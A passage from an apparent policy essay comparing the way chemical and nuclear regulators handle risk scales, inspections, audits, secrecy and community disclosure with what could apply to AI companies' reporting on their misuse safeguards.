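Chemical plants must calculate their scenarios in a prescribed way, so readers can compare them. The colours of many nuclear safety findings correspond to numbers: red means a problem raised the yearly chance of core damage by more than one in 10,000. Anthropic's "very low" and "low" have no such numerical definition. But nuclear security findings use a different method, because nobody can calculate how often terrorists will attack. AI developers have the same difficulty estimating misuse, so even a mature AI industry might never have a scale as precise as the one for reactor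 accidents.

The NRC also has experienced inspectors who work at the plants and can look at equipment themselves. An official who reads an AI company's quarterly summary can do nothing comparable. Outside auditors may help, but the evidence for them is thin even in an old industry like chemicals. EPA says independent audits clearly helped when it required them in enforcement settlements, but it has no numbers showing that replacing plants' own audits with independent ones would improve compliance generally. It is considering either dropping its requirement for independent audits or limiting it to plants with two accidents in five years and collecting data for a decade.

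Chemical plants generally have to update their risk management plans only every five years, unless something important changes, because their equipment changes slowly. An AI company's safeguards can change faster, so a SOC 2 report on them might cover twelve months in which the company replaced its classifiers twice. Audits would therefore need to be more frequent, or test whether the company checks its own changes reliably.

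People who attack a nuclear plant may get only one attempt, so hiding the guards' positions helps protect it. Chatbot users can keep trying different prompts. Nuclear secrecy is therefore a poor precedent for hiding what a classifier blocks, but a better one for hiding an unfixed gap in coverage or what triggers an account review.

The hardest part of the chemical arrangement to copy is its special access for neighbours. According to EPA, about 90% of the worst-case distances for toxic chemicals are within six miles, so the government can identify most of the people in danger and tell them more than it tells everyone else. But a virus made with a chatbot's help could kill people on any continent. AI companies could still give details to paying customers, as cloud companies do, but most potential victims would then get only the short report.
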